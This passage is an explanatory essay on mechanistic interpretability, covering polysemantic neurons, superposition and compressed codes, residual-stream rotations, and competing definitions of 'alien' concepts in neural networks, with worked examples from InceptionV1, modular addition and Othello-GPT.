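# Superposition, Distributed Coding and Alien Concepts in Neural Networks

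## Background: neurons, features and two ways of being unfamiliar

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, rather than writing the network's rules themselves, so people have to work out afterwards what the network computes. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to do this by examining the network's internal workings. One of the field's best-known observations is that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, which raises the question of whether such a network divides up the world as people do.

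The usual example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in it that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Chris Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert had already studied this neuron, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They searched the dataset for the photographs that activated it most, and they also generated pictures by starting from random noise and repeatedly making small changes to the pixels that increased the neuron's activity. This procedure tends to produce one extreme picture, so they generated several at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. The pictures for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

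There are two ways to interpret this. The neuron may represent a single concept that includes both cats and car fronts and for which people have no word. The network would then classify images using a distinction that nobody has made. Or the neuron may represent several ordinary concepts, including cat faces and car fronts, that have nothing in common except the neuron they share. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and the word "seemingly" allows for both interpretations.

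Olah and colleagues favoured the view that this neuron responds to several ordinary ideas. The generated pictures show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle quality common to all of them. AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk, describes how to test for such a quality. If the neuron responded to sleekness, for example, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should also activate it. According to the site, experiments like this on similar neurons turned up only cats and cars. These results rule out sleekness and any other quality that somebody thinks to test, but they are weaker evidence against a quality nobody has thought of, which is what the single-idea reading proposes.

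*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar neuron in DINOv2, a much newer vision model. The images that activate it most are just as hard to group under one description. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that neurons matching a single clean property of the input seem to be rare in large language models.

### Layers, activations and directions

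A layer is a set of neurons that compute at the same stage. In InceptionV1, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form the activation vector.

That list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. With two neurons, the point lies on a flat sheet. With five hundred, it lies in a space with five hundred axes. Nobody can picture that space, but it obeys the same geometry. The set of axes is a basis, and the neurons are only one possible choice of basis.

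A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 times neuron A minus 0.6 times neuron B. If A is at 3 and B at 4, the mixture is 2.4 minus 2.4, or zero. If A is at 4 and B at 1, it is 3.2 minus 0.6, or 2.6. Someone watching only neuron A would see a small rise from 3 to 4, even though whatever the direction represents went from absent to strongly present.

Some mixtures of this kind are meaningful. *Feature Visualization* adds a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and the picture that most excites the sum is a black-and-white mosaic. In word embeddings, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that language models use to represent words, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

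A property that the network represents may lie along an axis, so that one neuron tracks it, or at an angle to all the axes, so that no single neuron does. The architecture determines whether there is any reason to expect properties to line up with the axes. If a layer applies its cut-off at zero to each neuron separately, the axes affect the computation, and Elhage and colleagues say the layer has a privileged basis. A word embedding has no such step. One could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that computes exactly the same thing, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes the residual stream as having no privileged basis. The residual stream is the running total that every layer of a transformer, the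 architecture behind current language models, reads from and adds to.

Even a privileged basis only encourages features to match neurons and does not guarantee it. Some early neurons in InceptionV1 cleanly detect curves at one orientation each, but the same network contains a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A network may also represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In that case, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often look interpretable too, but less often than single neurons do, so neurons are a good place to start looking for features.

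### Features, concepts and ontologies

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, often as a direction in the space of activations. The field has not agreed on this or any other definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that are called features, including single neurons, directions, and the nodes of a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour), and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, still found a satisfying formal definition elusive. In most usages, a feature is something one can interfere with. Barez and colleagues require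 this, saying that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it, and this is what "uses" means in the definition above.

A concept is a reusable way of grouping or distinguishing things, which a person or a network uses in further thought or computation. "Financial institution" is the same concept in a news report and in a mortgage letter. The word "bank" can express that concept or mean the side of a river, depending on the rest of the sentence. A feature belongs to one network's activations, but two networks, or a network and a person, can share a concept.

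Barez and colleagues state explicitly that a concept need not have a natural human description, but they later use "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. Taken strictly, that usage would allow a network to have a concept but no feature for it, which is awkward for anyone studying unfamiliar concepts. The wider definition of "feature", which doesn't refer to humans, avoids this problem.

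An ontology is the full set of concepts that a person or a network uses to model the world. A botanist and a house painter looking at the same hedge have different ontologies. They share the concepts "leaf" and "green", but each also makes many distinctions that the other would need to learn.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers mainly use three tools to find features. One is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict one chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A probe can also find only properties that somebody thought to label.

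A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many dictionary entries at once. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and tries to name it.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) revisits the early layers of that network with this tool. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton raised the pressure to use few entries. Gorton chose these examples, so they don't show how often neurons split this way, and the cat-and-car neuron is not among them. Bağcı and colleagues split neurons without a second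 network. They collect the parts of images that activate a neuron most, group them by which neurons in the preceding layer activated it, and divide the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one for each group, so that the subunits add up exactly to the original.

Interventions change a network's activations while it is running. A researcher adds a direction to the activation vector, or removes it, and observes the effect on the output. This gives evidence about whether the network uses the direction, not only whether the direction is present. One such direction steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that finding it does not show that the model represents refusal in no other way.

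### A difference of code and a difference of concept

Suppose somebody finds two notebooks in an attic and cannot understand either. One contains a bread recipe written in cipher. Once the finder works out the key, they can read the recipe and have nothing further to learn. The other contains field notes, in plain English, by a person who spent forty years sorting soils by feel. The finder knows every word but still could not put a handful of earth on the right pile, because the notes rely on distinctions the finder has never drawn. To understand the notes, they would have to learn to sort soils themselves.

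The recipe is strange because of a coding difference, where two systems represent the same features with different patterns of activation. The soil notes are strange because of a conceptual difference, where two systems draw different distinctions, whatever code they use. The cat-and-car neuron is like the recipe if it represents several ordinary ideas. It is like the soil notes if it represents one idea that people lack, and that idea would be an alien concept. A researcher looking at the cat and car photographs would be equally puzzled in either case.

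Soil notes can also be in cipher, so a network could differ from people in both its code and its concepts. Its concepts can also differ when there is no cipher. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond when one side of a small image patch has fine detail and the other has smooth texture. These seem to help in finding the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Single neurons carry the feature, so the code is plain. Olah and colleagues had not expected any such feature and were confused by it at first, although it struck them as simple and natural once they understood it. The distinction was only mildly new to them, and they learned it without much trouble.

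Researchers use "alien" loosely enough to cover all of this. Sharkey and colleagues write of the "potentially alien cognition" of AI models and call for methods to uncover previously unknown concepts in them. Barez and colleagues observe that interpretability research mostly deals with concepts people readily understand and has underexplored those that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category. A shortage of reported alien concepts is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

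### What oversight involves

The distinction matters for oversight, in which people check what an AI system represents, intends and does. If a model screens job applications, testers can observe whom it rejects, although Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The model might also represent an applicant's age, inferred from the year of a degree, even if the age never appears in the output. What the model intends, meaning only the outcome its computation steers towards, may be even harder to observe. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly include among their field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour.

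A coding difference and a conceptual difference would hinder an inspector at different stages. With a coding difference, the applicant's age is spread across the activations of many neurons, so an inspector who reads the neurons one at a time will miss it. With a conceptual difference, the inspector has an accurate list of the model's features but cannot follow how one of them sorts applicants. An intervention may show that this feature changes who gets rejected, but the inspector still cannot judge whether it is a fair reason to reject anybody.

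## How a compressed code hides familiar features

One reason a network spreads its features over many neurons is that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are properties worth tracking.

The standard model of this situation is the equation y = Az. The list z contains n numbers, most of them zero, that give how strongly each feature is present in the current input. The list y contains the activations of the layer's m neurons. A is a table with m rows and n columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer as being in superposition if its activations have this form and m is smaller than n. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other,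 so some of the n feature directions must overlap.

A network could also meet that definition by mixing its features so that they can't be recovered. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adopts a stricter definition. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder, a procedure that turns y back into feature values, must be able to recover each feature to a chosen accuracy.

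### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take negative values, and must represent whether a photograph contains a cat, a car or printed text. Each feature's direction is then an arrow on a flat sheet. The arrows all have length 1 and are spaced as far apart as possible, with cat at 30 degrees, car at 150 and text at 270. A cat sets the neurons to (0.87, 0.5), a car to (−0.87, 0.5) and text to (0, −1).

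The second neuron's value is 0.5 for both a cat and a car. The first neuron has opposite signs for the two, so the two neurons together distinguish them. Although this network represents no quality that cats and cars share, somebody who watches only the second neuron might conclude that it detects one.

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For a photograph of a cat, the cat reading is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 (0.87 is rounded). The car reading is −0.75 + 0.25, or −0.5, and the text reading is also −0.5. A ReLU, the same cut-off at zero that InceptionV1's neurons use, then turns the negative readings into 0, leaving exactly 1, 0, 0. The arrangement is symmetrical, so a car alone or text alone is also recovered exactly. A faint cat with a value of 0.3 gives 0.3, 0,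 0.

When a photograph contains both a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the three readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder therefore recovers the cat and the car at only half strength. This is interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the readout of another when their directions overlap. If text is present as well, the three arrows cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an empty photograph.

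A better decoder can fix only one of these two failures, the photograph of a cat and a car. It takes the three dot products before the ReLU (0.5, 0.5 and −1), subtracts the lowest from each and divides the results by 1.5, which gives 1, 1, 0. This works for every photograph in which at least one of the three features is missing. Shi and colleagues point out, for this same arrangement, that no decoder can fix the case where all three are equally present, because the activations are the same as those for an empty photograph. So when one decoder misreads a feature, another may still be able to recover it.

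### Why sparse features can be recovered

With n unknowns and only m equations, infinitely many lists z fit any given y. Knowing that z is sparse, with at most k nonzero entries, makes the calculation possible. Suppose two different sparse lists, z and z′, produced the same activations. Then A(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries. So if no combination of up to 2k columns of A cancels out, only one sparse list can fit.

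Compressed sensing, the field of mathematics that studies such problems, uses a slightly stronger condition called the restricted isometry property. The table A must roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists, so that different lists don't produce nearly the same y. Random tables meet this condition with high probability once m is on the order of k ln(n/k). A decoder can then find the right list by choosing, among all the lists that fit y, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

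For a million features of which ten are active at once, k ln(n/k) is about 115, and the true requirement is some constant multiple of this. Going from a million features to a billion raises the figure only to about 184, while going from ten active features to twenty nearly doubles it. The requirement therefore grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the number of possible features.

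Liu and colleagues note that if either condition fails, some reconstruction error cannot be removed. They count this as a real difference between two systems, since one can separate features that the other cannot. The three-feature example is close to this limit. If features could take negative values, a cat and a car together would be indistinguishable from text with a value of −1. The better decoder succeeds only because the amount of text in a photograph cannot be negative.

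A network also cannot run an elaborate search each time it needs a feature. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it matters how many features a plain dot product can read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a nearly complete answer. It assigns each feature two directions, one for the network to write it and one for a probe to read it. Interference is then the dot product of one feature's reading direction with another's writing direction. The writing directions for "cat" and "happy" therefore need not be at right angles, as long as each feature's reading direction is at right angles to the other's writing direction.

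Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² ln n neurons are enough for such probes, and that the number can't be much smaller. For a million features with ten active, that is about 1,400 neurons rather than 115, again leaving out constants, and doubling the number of active features now quadruples that figure. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't reduce it much. Even so, the number of features that plain dot products can read grows exponentially with the number of neurons, if the number of features active at once stays fixed.

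### What small trained networks learn

These results show that good codes exist, but training might not find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues looked for such codes in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features to y = Az. It then estimated each feature by taking the dot product of y with the direction that encoded it, adding a constant for that feature and applying a ReLU. Training reduced the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers had chosen. They also trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

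With twenty features and five neurons, the version without a ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. The version with a ReLU did the same when most features were present in most inputs. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. A smaller network, with five features and two neurons, kept only two features when they were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

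Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. Without a ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, so storing an extra feature is never worthwhile. When only one feature is present, a ReLU removes negative interference without affecting the true signal. Adding a small negative constant before the ReLU also removes weak positive interference, although it weakens the true signal a little.

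Shi and colleagues work out the tradeoff when two features share one neuron, with one feature setting it to 1 and the other to −1. The features are independent, and each is present with probability p. The ReLU decoder makes an error only when both are present, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always decoding the other as absent gives an error of p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If each feature occurs in one input in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

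The learned directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues described them by calculating the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, which is the squared length of its direction divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. In the cat, car and text example, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three features together fill the two neurons. In networks with 400 features and 30 neurons, the fractions clustered at a few values, such as three quarters for features arranged as a tetrahedron, one half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons. The team suspected that these shapes resulted partly from the set-up. Shi and colleagues report that other loss functions and correlated data produce different arrangements.

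How features share directions depends on which ones occur together. The networks tended to assign opposite directions to features that never occur together, so that they cannot interfere, and perpendicular directions to features that often do. When there was too little room for that, the networks sometimes merged two co-occurring features, storing what they had in common and discarding the difference. No decoder can then separate the two, even if a person can tell them apart, so merging is not superposition.

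*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines the case where all features are equally important and equally frequent. Even then, narrow networks represent some features with substantial directions and others with almost none. As the network gets wider, the number of features it represents rises continuously until every feature has its own direction.

In all these experiments, the researchers built the inputs out of separate, sparse features. The results show that training can find a compressed code when the world has that structure, but they can't show that the world has it or that real networks use such codes.

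### How many features real models store

Nobody has the list z for a real network, so estimates of its length are indirect. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites 2024 work that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. This is orders of magnitude more than the number of dimensions in the model's activations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 dictionary entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, typically with a few thousand dimensions. They treat the true number of features as unknown and probably very large. These figures are not counts of a network's features, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and an entry need not match anything the network uses.

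The number of features is known at one place in a language model, the last step. There, the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary by comparing its activations with a direction for that token. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study that treated each token as a feature. If the directions spread out evenly, their average squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the model's prediction error that comes from interference should then fall in proportion to 1/m as models get wider, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. In a set of openly available language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. This match supports the idea for the last step, but other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent. The study also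 did not measure the earlier layers, where most of the puzzling neurons are.

Storing a feature also takes fewer neurons than computing a new one. A layer of m neurons can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. Shi and colleagues review a proof of a much lower limit on computing combinations of features, such as "cat and car both present". A network with a fixed number of layers of that width, and limited precision in its weights, can be made to compute any chosen list of these combinations only if the list is no longer than about m²/log m. This is still far more than m, so it leaves plenty of room for superposition in computation, but the number of features a network can store is a poor guide to how much it can compute with them.

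### Rotating the code

The cat-and-car neuron in the two-neuron example owes its strange behaviour partly to where the axes happen to lie. Rotate all three arrows anticlockwise by 60 degrees, and the neurons take these values instead:

| Photograph of | Neurons before rotation | Neurons after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Car | −0.87, 0.5 | −0.87, −0.5 |
| Text | 0, −1 | 0.87, −0.5 |

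The second neuron used to be positive for cats and cars. Now it is positive only for cats, and anyone who studied it would call it a cat detector. The first neuron used to tell cats and cars apart, and now it tells text and cars apart. But the angles between the arrows are the same, and if the decoder uses the rotated directions, so are all the dot products and outputs. The rotation replaces A with OA, where O is a table that rotates vectors without stretching them. The readout depends only on the dot products between columns, and (OA)ᵀ(OA) = AᵀA because multiplying by OᵀO changes nothing.

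The same procedure works on the residual stream of full-size language models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes rotating the stream by building the rotation into the weights that write to it and the opposite rotation into the weights that read from it. The nonlinear step in the middle of each layer then receives exactly the same numbers as before. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the outputs stay the same, so someone could use a rotation to disguise a copied model. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so that they can run with four-bit numbers. LayerNorm, a common component, interferes with this procedure because it subtracts the average of all the entries and so treats one direction differently from the rest.

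Training may produce such rotations on its own. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from experiments on small transformers, that copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting points compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If this is right, two networks could share all their features and differ only in how they encode them, even if no entry of the residual stream meant the same thing in both. This is still a hypothesis, and the largest model named in the paper's title, Pythia-70m, is tiny by current standards.

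The argument holds only if nothing acts on the rotated numbers one neuron at a time. Suppose each of the two neurons in the example applied a ReLU before passing on its value. In the original position, text would become (0, 0), while a cat and a car would still be distinguishable. After the rotation, text would become (0.87, 0) and the car would become (0, 0), so the two networks would no longer compute the same thing. In a layer with a privileged basis, a mixed neuron therefore needs an explanation other than an arbitrary choice of axes.

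Elhage and colleagues showed that neurons can mix features when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. They trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, each with a ReLU. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature and the other five were not represented. When the features were very sparse, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every neuron helped represent several features. In another experiment, a network with 40 hidden neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but all the neurons were highly mixed when the features were sparse enough.

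### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise in at least three ways in a network with no more features than neurons, so a polysemantic neuron is not necessarily a sign of superposition.

The simplest way for a code to hide features is to place them at right angles to each other but not along the neuron axes. If two features lie at 45 and 135 degrees in a two-neuron layer, the second neuron responds equally to both, although rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. Even in a layer with a privileged basis, training only weakly pushes sparse features to line up with neurons, because sharing a neuron causes interference only on the rare inputs that contain both features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks had enough neurons to give every feature its own, but still developed neurons that responded to several. The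 random starting weights happened to link several features most strongly to the same neuron, and training didn't separate them.

Sometimes a neuron responds to a mixture of quantities because the mixture is useful in a calculation. The product of two numbers x and y equals a quarter of (x + y)² minus a quarter of (x − y)², and a network of ReLU neurons can approximate these squares more easily than it can multiply directly. Some of its neurons will then respond to x + y, and a researcher who varies x and y separately will find that these neurons respond to changes in either one. The network isn't compressing anything in this case, since it has at least two neurons for only two quantities.

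Features also need not be directions. A network could mark a property by making exactly one of two neurons active, and mark its absence by making both active or neither. Each neuron would then be active for some inputs with the property and some without it, and no weighted sum of the two activations would separate the cases. The equation y = Az doesn't describe such a layer, so looking for overlapping directions in it would be a mistake. Shi and colleagues list evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions at once, but nobody knows how common such representations are.

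The remaining possibility is a code in which each item has its own pattern of activity across all the neurons. A network that has to memorize a long list might assign each item an arbitrary combination of active and inactive neurons, much as a library might number its books in order of purchase. About half the items would activate any given neuron, but they would have nothing in common for the neuron to detect, just as the books with a 7 in their number would have no common subject.

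We therefore can't tell these cases apart by listing the unrelated things that activate a neuron. Establishing superposition requires showing that the directions overlap and that more features can be read back than there are neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained model. Results from toy models make lack of room a plausible cause of many mixed neurons, especially in language models, where a single layer must handle an enormous number of rare topics.

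### Distributed representations

The idea of spreading information over many neurons is much older than the term superposition. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), contrast the hypothesis that single neurons match interpretable variables with the distributed representations associated with Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and their colleagues. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A code can be distributed whether or not there are more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition, if the feature directions are at right angles.

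*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to separate two ideas within the older term. Suppose a network has to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each object. It could use eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a green square activates two of them. Olah calls this eight-neuron code composition. Or it could use four, which have sixteen possible on-off patterns, and assign each object its own pattern. Olah regards this as superposition taken to its extreme, with whole objects as the features. The memorized list above uses the same kind of code, so whether it counts as superposition depends on whether we call each item a feature.

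Composition and superposition compete for the same space. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m settings. If n features can occur in any combination, the network has to distinguish 2^n cases, so n cannot be larger than m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the layer can give each of 2^m items its own setting, but then it cannot represent two items at once, and the next layer cannot pick out all the green items with a simple weighted sum. Sparse features allow a compromise because most combinations never arise when only a few features occur together. The network can use the spare settings to store more features.

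*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work on distributed codes also treated overlap between related features as useful, and it reports evidence of such meaningful overlap for a small set of features that people had rated. If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" overlap because the animals are alike, then a dog will raise the reading for "wolf", and what the network has learned about one will partly carry over to the other. This is still interference by the definition used for the cat and the car, but removing it would also remove information about which things resemble each other.

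## What makes a concept alien

Someone who found the soil notebook could eventually learn its author's concepts by sorting enough soil. Some researchers would call those concepts alien, while others reserve the word for concepts that no amount of practice could teach. Three recent papers define alien concepts as concepts that a machine has and people don't, but they differ on what counts as people having a concept.

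### Three definitions

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write M for the set of machine concepts and H for the set of human ones, and focus on M − H, the concepts that machines have and people don't. They assume, rather than show, that this set isn't empty. They also expect that concepts that seem to be in both sets, such as sentiment or good code, would probably differ between models and people on close inspection. Their definition doesn't mention how hard a concept is to learn, and they describe some chess concepts that grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable".

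*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts with the same subtraction, then excludes machine concepts that people could come to understand with effort, a translation or a good explanation. It reserves the name "Alien Concepts" for those that are effectively untranslatable into human terms and also matter to the model's computation. An untranslatable concept that never affected the output would not cause anyone a problem.

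They need this definition to state a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, and its weak version that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people may take as long as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. The principle is modelled on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind in its class.

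Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave defining the classes to later work. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability depends on the weak version, because researchers could not explain a model to people if most of its important concepts were incomprehensible, which is only a reason to hope the principle is true. The comparison with computers also has a weak point, because someone with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand and still not know what any of its features were for.

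*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the third definition. It defines xeno-representations as the distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to concepts they have. Its main addition is to separate designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers designate a representation by saying how to find it, when it is active and what happens when they change it. They interpret it by saying what distinction it encodes, which they may be unable to do even when they can designate it.

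Pierucci and colleagues look for three signs of a xeno-representation: the structure turns up reliably across contexts, interventions on it change what the model computes, and attempts to describe it in words give weak or unstable results. The last sign depends on the currently available methods, so a structure will no longer count as a xeno-representation if someone finds a good description of it. Pierucci and colleagues seem content with this, since they hope that research will move from designation towards ordinary understanding wherever possible.

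### Four grades of difficulty

The easiest alien concepts to understand have no name but can be described in a phrase. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian requires separate words for lighter and darker blue. English has one word for both, but English speakers grasp the distinction immediately. Some neurons in InceptionV1 represent a concept of this kind, responding to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other.

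Other concepts take practice. A description can direct the learner to the right examples but can't replace them, as with the soils.

Some concepts are harder to grasp because people can describe them only at great length. Suppose a network treats 40,000 of a bank's customers as one group because of many small regularities in its training data, and no short rule picks them out. A list of their names would completely describe the group, and anybody could check a name against it, but nobody could keep it in mind or reason with it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They reply that people would struggle to use it, as they would if they had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one.

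The last grade contains concepts that no explanation, practice or tool could convey to humans. Nobody has produced an example, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they had one, because a concept that nobody has understood yet looks the same as one that nobody ever will understand.

| Grade | Example | Who would call it alien |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed but easily described | Fine detail on one side of a patch only | Hewitt and colleagues; Pierucci and colleagues in some of their examples |
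| Learnable with practice | Soils sorted by feel | Hewitt and colleagues; Pierucci and colleagues, until somebody learns it |
| Describable only at great length | 40,000 customers with no short rule | Hewitt and colleagues; Pierucci and colleagues; Ayonrinde and Jaburi only if time and tools don't help |
| Beyond human grasp | None known | All three |

Xeno-representations are the hardest to place among the four grades. Pierucci and colleagues introduce them as a stronger possibility than concepts that people are capable of representing, which suggests the last grade. But their formal definition requires only that people lack an adequate counterpart now. Their first hypothetical example is the "echoid", a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter. They say that people could describe it completely, so by their own definition it shouldn't count. Since we can't tell from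 the term "xeno-representation" how hard something is to understand, it seems better to use "alien" for all four grades and say which one is meant.

The middle two grades could also go in the opposite order, because the amount of practice a concept takes is separate from the number of words it takes. An expert may sort soils perfectly without being able to say how, and a clerk can apply a 40,000-name list that nobody could learn.

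A concept can be easy to understand even for people who lack the sense organ to perceive it. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of an electronic nose, which records how an array of gas sensors responds to a vapour over time. A network trained on those signals might group vapours in a way that no person could smell. A chemist might still explain the grouping in a sentence, just as physicists explain infrared light to people who can't see it.

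### Strange methods and strange goals

People also call AI systems alien for reasons unrelated to concepts. Pierucci and colleagues list three: a system may have capabilities that people lack, goals that people don't share, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once somebody writes them down.

A program that tried to maximize the number of invoices with prime numbers would have a goal that no accountant shares, but any accountant could learn the concepts involved within minutes. Conversely, a network might sort the post correctly using a concept that nobody can follow. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) treat metasemantics, which concerns what gives a word or a state its meaning, as a separate matter. A network's state could mean "cat" for quite different reasons than the English word does, and the concept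 would still be ordinary.

A strange method is the easiest of these to mistake for a strange concept. In 2023, Neel Nanda and four co-authors worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles.

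Suppose the numbers wrap round at 113. The number a then sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is how many times the whole list goes round the circle. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. It scores each possible answer c by how well its angle matches, which amounts to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1. With k = 1, however, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, so a small error could tip the result. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of k and adds up the scores. If the second circle has k = 20, for example, the right answer scores 2 and its closest rivals, six places away on either side, score about 1.87.

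People don't add like this, but the inputs are ordinary numbers, the output is their ordinary sum, and the steps in between are school trigonometry. Nobody groups numbers by whether they are "near the top of the circle with k = 20", but the formula describes that group completely, so it belongs to the easiest grade. Unfamiliar methods probably involve many such intermediate groupings.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds something similar in general-purpose language models. They represent a number as a point on a helix, where the position along the helix records the number's size and the position around it records the number's place in a repeating cycle. The paper presents strong evidence that certain components turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. It does not establish exactly how, though it suggests they may use the identity above. Researchers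 therefore know what this representation means but not how the model computes it, the reverse of their position with a xeno-representation.

According to the paper, models may not all add in the same way. The helix for the sum matters less to the output of one model, Llama3.1-8B, and some one-layer transformers use a different method called "Pizza", which obtains the cosine of an angle from the cosine of half that angle. Two networks could use these different methods and still have the same concepts and give the same answers about the same numbers.

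### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorized the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

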